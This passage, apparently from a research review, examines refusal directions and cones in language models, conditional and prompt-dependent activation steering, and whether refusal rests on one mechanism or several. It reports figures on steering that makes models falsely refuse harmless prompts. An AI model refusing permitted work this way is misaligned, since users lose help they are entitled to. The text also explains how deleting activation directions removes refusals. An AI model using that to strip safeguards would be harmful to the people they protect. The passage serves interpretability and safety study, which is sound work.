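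$$\mathcal{R}_n = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{excluding zero}.$$

With two directions the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is like the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative multiples because adding $-b_1$ would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. Every direction in a refusal cone should meet the three aims, so the search scored random directions from inside the cone as well as the $b_i$ at its edges.

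The researchers report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and deleting each one from the model separately. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these deletions had little effect, and this began at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. When the researchers added directions to induce refusal, nearly all of them worked, even those from large cones.

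A single mechanism can produce a whole cone of directions that each remove refusal when deleted. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers in its activation exceeds 3, and a refused prompt has the activation $(2,2)$. Deleting $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,2)$, and deleting $(0,1)$ leaves $(2,0)$, so either deletion lowers the sum to 2. Deleting the direction halfway between them leaves $(0,0)$. Deleting any direction from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ lowers the sum to 2 or less, so every direction in this cone stops the refusal, even though refusal depends on only one sum. Deleting $(0.71, -0.71)$, which is outside the cone, leaves the activation unchanged.

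If the model instead adds up $n$ equal numbers, deleting one edge direction removes only $1/n$ of the sum, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. Deleting a direction near an edge would then have less effect as the cone gained dimensions, much as it did in the experiments, even if there were only one mechanism.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to truth. They gave models simple statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. Deleting a direction was supposed to change the answer to a true statement from "Yes" to "No". The table gives the average percentage of answers that changed, by the number of dimensions in the cone:

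| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

The results for Qwen 3B suggest that the search does not always find the best cone. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so a better two-dimensional cone than the one with 45.1 percent probably exists. It is also unclear whether these cones represent truth. The search rewarded directions that, when deleted, changed the model's answer on true statements from "Yes" to "No" and, when added, changed its answer on false statements from "No" to "Yes". A direction for saying "Yes" would have both effects. Questions to which the truthful answer is "No" would distinguish a direction for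 truth from a direction for saying "Yes".

### Representational independence

Deleting one direction can change an activation's component along a perpendicular direction in later layers, because those layers work from the edited activation. Suppose an activation is $(3,1)$ and the next layer adds the first number to the second, which gives $(3,4)$. If a researcher deletes the direction $(1,0)$ before that layer, the activation becomes $(0,1)$ and the layer leaves it unchanged. The second number, which is the component along the perpendicular direction, is then 1 instead of 4.

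Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in language models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that deleting either one reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v\big),$$

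where $x_{-v}$ is the activation when the researcher deletes $v$ throughout the model. In practice, they added a penalty to the search for any change in these similarities over the first 90 percent of the layers.

The search found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but still more than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together had a larger effect, and deleting four worked better than deleting the difference in means. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

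The model that refuses when a sum exceeds 3 shows why this does not follow. Deleting either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ leaves the other direction's number unchanged. (The cosine similarities would change because the activation becomes shorter, but hardly at all if it contained thousands of other numbers.) The model still adds the two numbers, so deleting both directions lowers the sum further than deleting one. The criterion tests whether two directions affect each other, not whether a later part of the model combines them. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions on the same example responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

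### A different direction for each prompt

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that adding one vector to every activation is too simple when activations form clusters. Their method computes a vector for each input in three steps:

1. Divide the activations for each of the two sets of prompts into $K$ clusters of nearby points. Let $a_i$ be the centres of the clusters for prompts that show the behaviour, and $b_j$ the centres for the contrast set.
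2. Match the clusters by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The cost of moving a prompt from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ is the squared distance between their centres, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of all prompts that the solution moves between them. An extra term favours spreading each cluster over several matches.
3. For a new activation $x$, average the shifts between matched clusters, giving more weight to clusters close to $x$:

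$$\hat{v}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, k(x,a_i)\,(b_j - a_i)}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, k(x,a_i)}.$$

The function $k(x,a_i)$ shrinks as the distance between $x$ and $a_i$ grows.

Suppose a model falsely refuses equal numbers of household questions, centred on $(0,2)$, and programming questions, centred on $(8,0)$. The household questions it answers are centred on $(0,0)$ and the programming questions it answers on $(6,0)$. The squared distance between the refused and answered centres is 4 within each subject, but 40 and 64 if the subjects are swapped. Refused questions are therefore matched with answered ones on the same subject, which gives shifts of $(0,-2)$ for household questions and $(-2,0)$ for programming questions. A global vector would apply their average, $(-1,-1)$, to every prompt. The clustered method applies mostly the first shift near the household questions and mostly the second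 near the programming questions, without subject labels.

For deletion, the method scales $\hat{v}(x)$ to length one and removes the activation's component along it. This removes mainly the second number for household questions and mainly the first for programming questions. Because different prompts lose different components, the two sets may still have different averages, so this deletion does not guarantee linear guardedness.

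In tests on refusal in seven models, the prompt-dependent vectors outperformed one global vector by 1 to 7 percentage points for steering and by up to 5 for deletion. These gains are less certain than their consistency suggests, because the test set had only 104 prompts, so one point is about one prompt. The researchers also tried different numbers of clusters, and in at least two models the main result equals the best of these trials, while the global vector ($K=1$) had only one trial. Using more clusters did not reliably improve the results.

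However, success depends on how the clusters are matched. With five clusters in Qwen2.5 7B, steering succeeded on 95 percent of the prompts with optimal transport, on 77 percent when each cluster was matched to its nearest counterpart, and on 42 percent when each was matched equally to all of them. Steering with the global vector succeeded on 91 percent, so a badly matched set of directions can be much worse than a single one.

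Abdullaev and colleagues also tried to make models write less toxic text. Here the comparison was with Linear-AcT, which applies one linear transformation to all inputs. A classifier judged these percentages of the outputs toxic:

| Model | Unmodified | Linear-AcT | Prompt-dependent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 |

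The improvement in Gemma is about as large as the variation between runs, but it is clearer in the other two models. The paper's claim that the method does not reduce general language ability is too strong, because perplexity on Wikipedia text rose in all three models. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts the text less well. In Llama, it rose from 9.17 to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and to 9.85 with the prompt-dependent vectors.

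### Deciding whether to intervene

Conditional activation steering (CAST) also treats prompts differently, but the prompt determines only whether to intervene, not which direction to use. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a condition vector $c$ for a kind of prompt and a behaviour vector $v$ for refusal. The edit is

$$x' = x + f(x)\,\alpha\, v,$$

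where $f(x)$ is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it does not. Every prompt that meets the condition gets the same $v$. By contrast, SADI, another method described in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), generates a new vector from each input.

CAST decides whether a prompt meets the condition by comparing the similarity between the activation and $c$ with a threshold. A search over the training prompts selects the layer, the threshold and whether the similarity must be above or below it. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except the chosen kind of prompt, which could keep a health assistant to questions about health. Researchers could control deletion in the same way, for example by deleting a false-refusal direction only on programming questions.

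In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on harmful prompts and only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent on harmless ones. But the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless prompts used to build the condition vector.

CAST did poorly on less familiar prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1 8B, CAST intervened when the similarity fell below the threshold, as it did for most of the mathematics problems. Hermes 2 Pro had the same type of rule, with a threshold of 0.048, so CAST intervened on activations almost perpendicular to the condition vector. Most directions are almost perpendicular to it, so such a rule may apply to many prompts that merely differ from the harmless training set.

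Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested CAST on harmless prompts that shared either the structure or the alarming words of harmful ones. Models answered these percentages of them:

| Model | Unmodified | Unconditional steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2 | 63.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 98.8 | 28.4 | 76.8 |

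The condition prevented many false refusals, but far from all. In Llama, a similar structure caused more of the remaining false refusals than alarming words did, while in Gemma alarming words caused more. A general benchmark would not have revealed the problem, since CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points. Even unconditional steering, which made Llama refuse about half of these harmless prompts, lowered the score by only 6.2 points.

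### Several mechanisms, several routes or a flexible search

A model with many working refusal directions may have several mechanisms for refusing. Alternatively, the directions may all act on the same mechanism, or the search may be flexible enough to find working directions whether or not the model normally uses them.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides the best evidence for a common mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B, the researchers built refusal vectors at the same layer using a difference in means and two kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then identified each vector's circuit, the set of connections between model components that carries its effect. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 percent of the effect. The circuits overlapped by about 90 percent, and a circuit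 found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent of the effect.

The vectors may lead to the same circuit because they share a small part. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the different vectors agreed on some of the entries that mattered. The experiment used steering, so it does not show whether deletions work through a common circuit. Repeating it by deleting representationally independent directions would test Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion directly. If blocking the circuit for one direction left the effect of another intact, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms.

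Separate mechanisms should also differ in what they control. For example, deleting one direction might stop refusals on safety grounds but not refusals for missing information, and deleting another might do the reverse. Joad and colleagues describe a shared core of refusal features, which fits better with several directions acting through one mechanism than with separate mechanisms. Prompt-dependent vectors are compatible with either view, because prompts with different starting activations may need different shifts to reach the same result.

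*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour isn't enough to determine a single correct steering vector. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's outputs by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each output to each number in the activation. Adding any vector $u$ with $Ju = 0$ to $v$ therefore gives about the same outputs. Because $J$ varies between prompts, there may not be a $u$ that satisfies this exactly for all of them. But most experiments measure only one number, such as a refusal score. As in the earlier example of a model that responds only to $w \cdot x$, adding a vector perpendicular to $w$ then doesn't change the measurement, so there can be thousands of dimensions of equivalent steering vectors.

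For each trait tested, such as formality, politeness or sentiment, two extraction methods gave vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with one or the other produced text with similar levels of the trait. This would also happen if neither vector had much effect, so each needs to be compared with no steering.

Deletion allows fewer such equivalents than steering does. Adding an irrelevant vector to a steering vector doesn't change its effect, but a deleted direction must have length one. If half of its squared length is irrelevant to both the prompt's activation and the behaviour, deletion has only half the effect. Five-dimensional cones that work for deletion are therefore harder to explain by such equivalents alone, though deleting at every layer gives the search more chances to succeed.

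Researchers could measure that flexibility with a control experiment that runs the same search for an arbitrary behaviour, such as opening every answer with an unrelated word. If the search found equally large cones, their size would reveal little about refusal. Researchers could also check whether the amount of each direction in the model's activations on ordinary prompts predicts which prompts it refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text can be optimised to reduce the amount of one independent direction, but activations on ordinary prompts may not vary along it.

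The number of directions might depend on how a model learned to word its refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) conjectures that the training updates for refusals help create the refusal direction. It measures how varied the opening tokens of the training refusals are by their stable rank, which equals 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and 2 if two openings are equally common. The paper argues that more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove by deleting a single direction. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model to refuse the same requests, some with a single opening and others with many. If the copies with more openings had larger cones, the size of a cone would partly reflect the wording of refusals rather than the number of mechanisms behind them.
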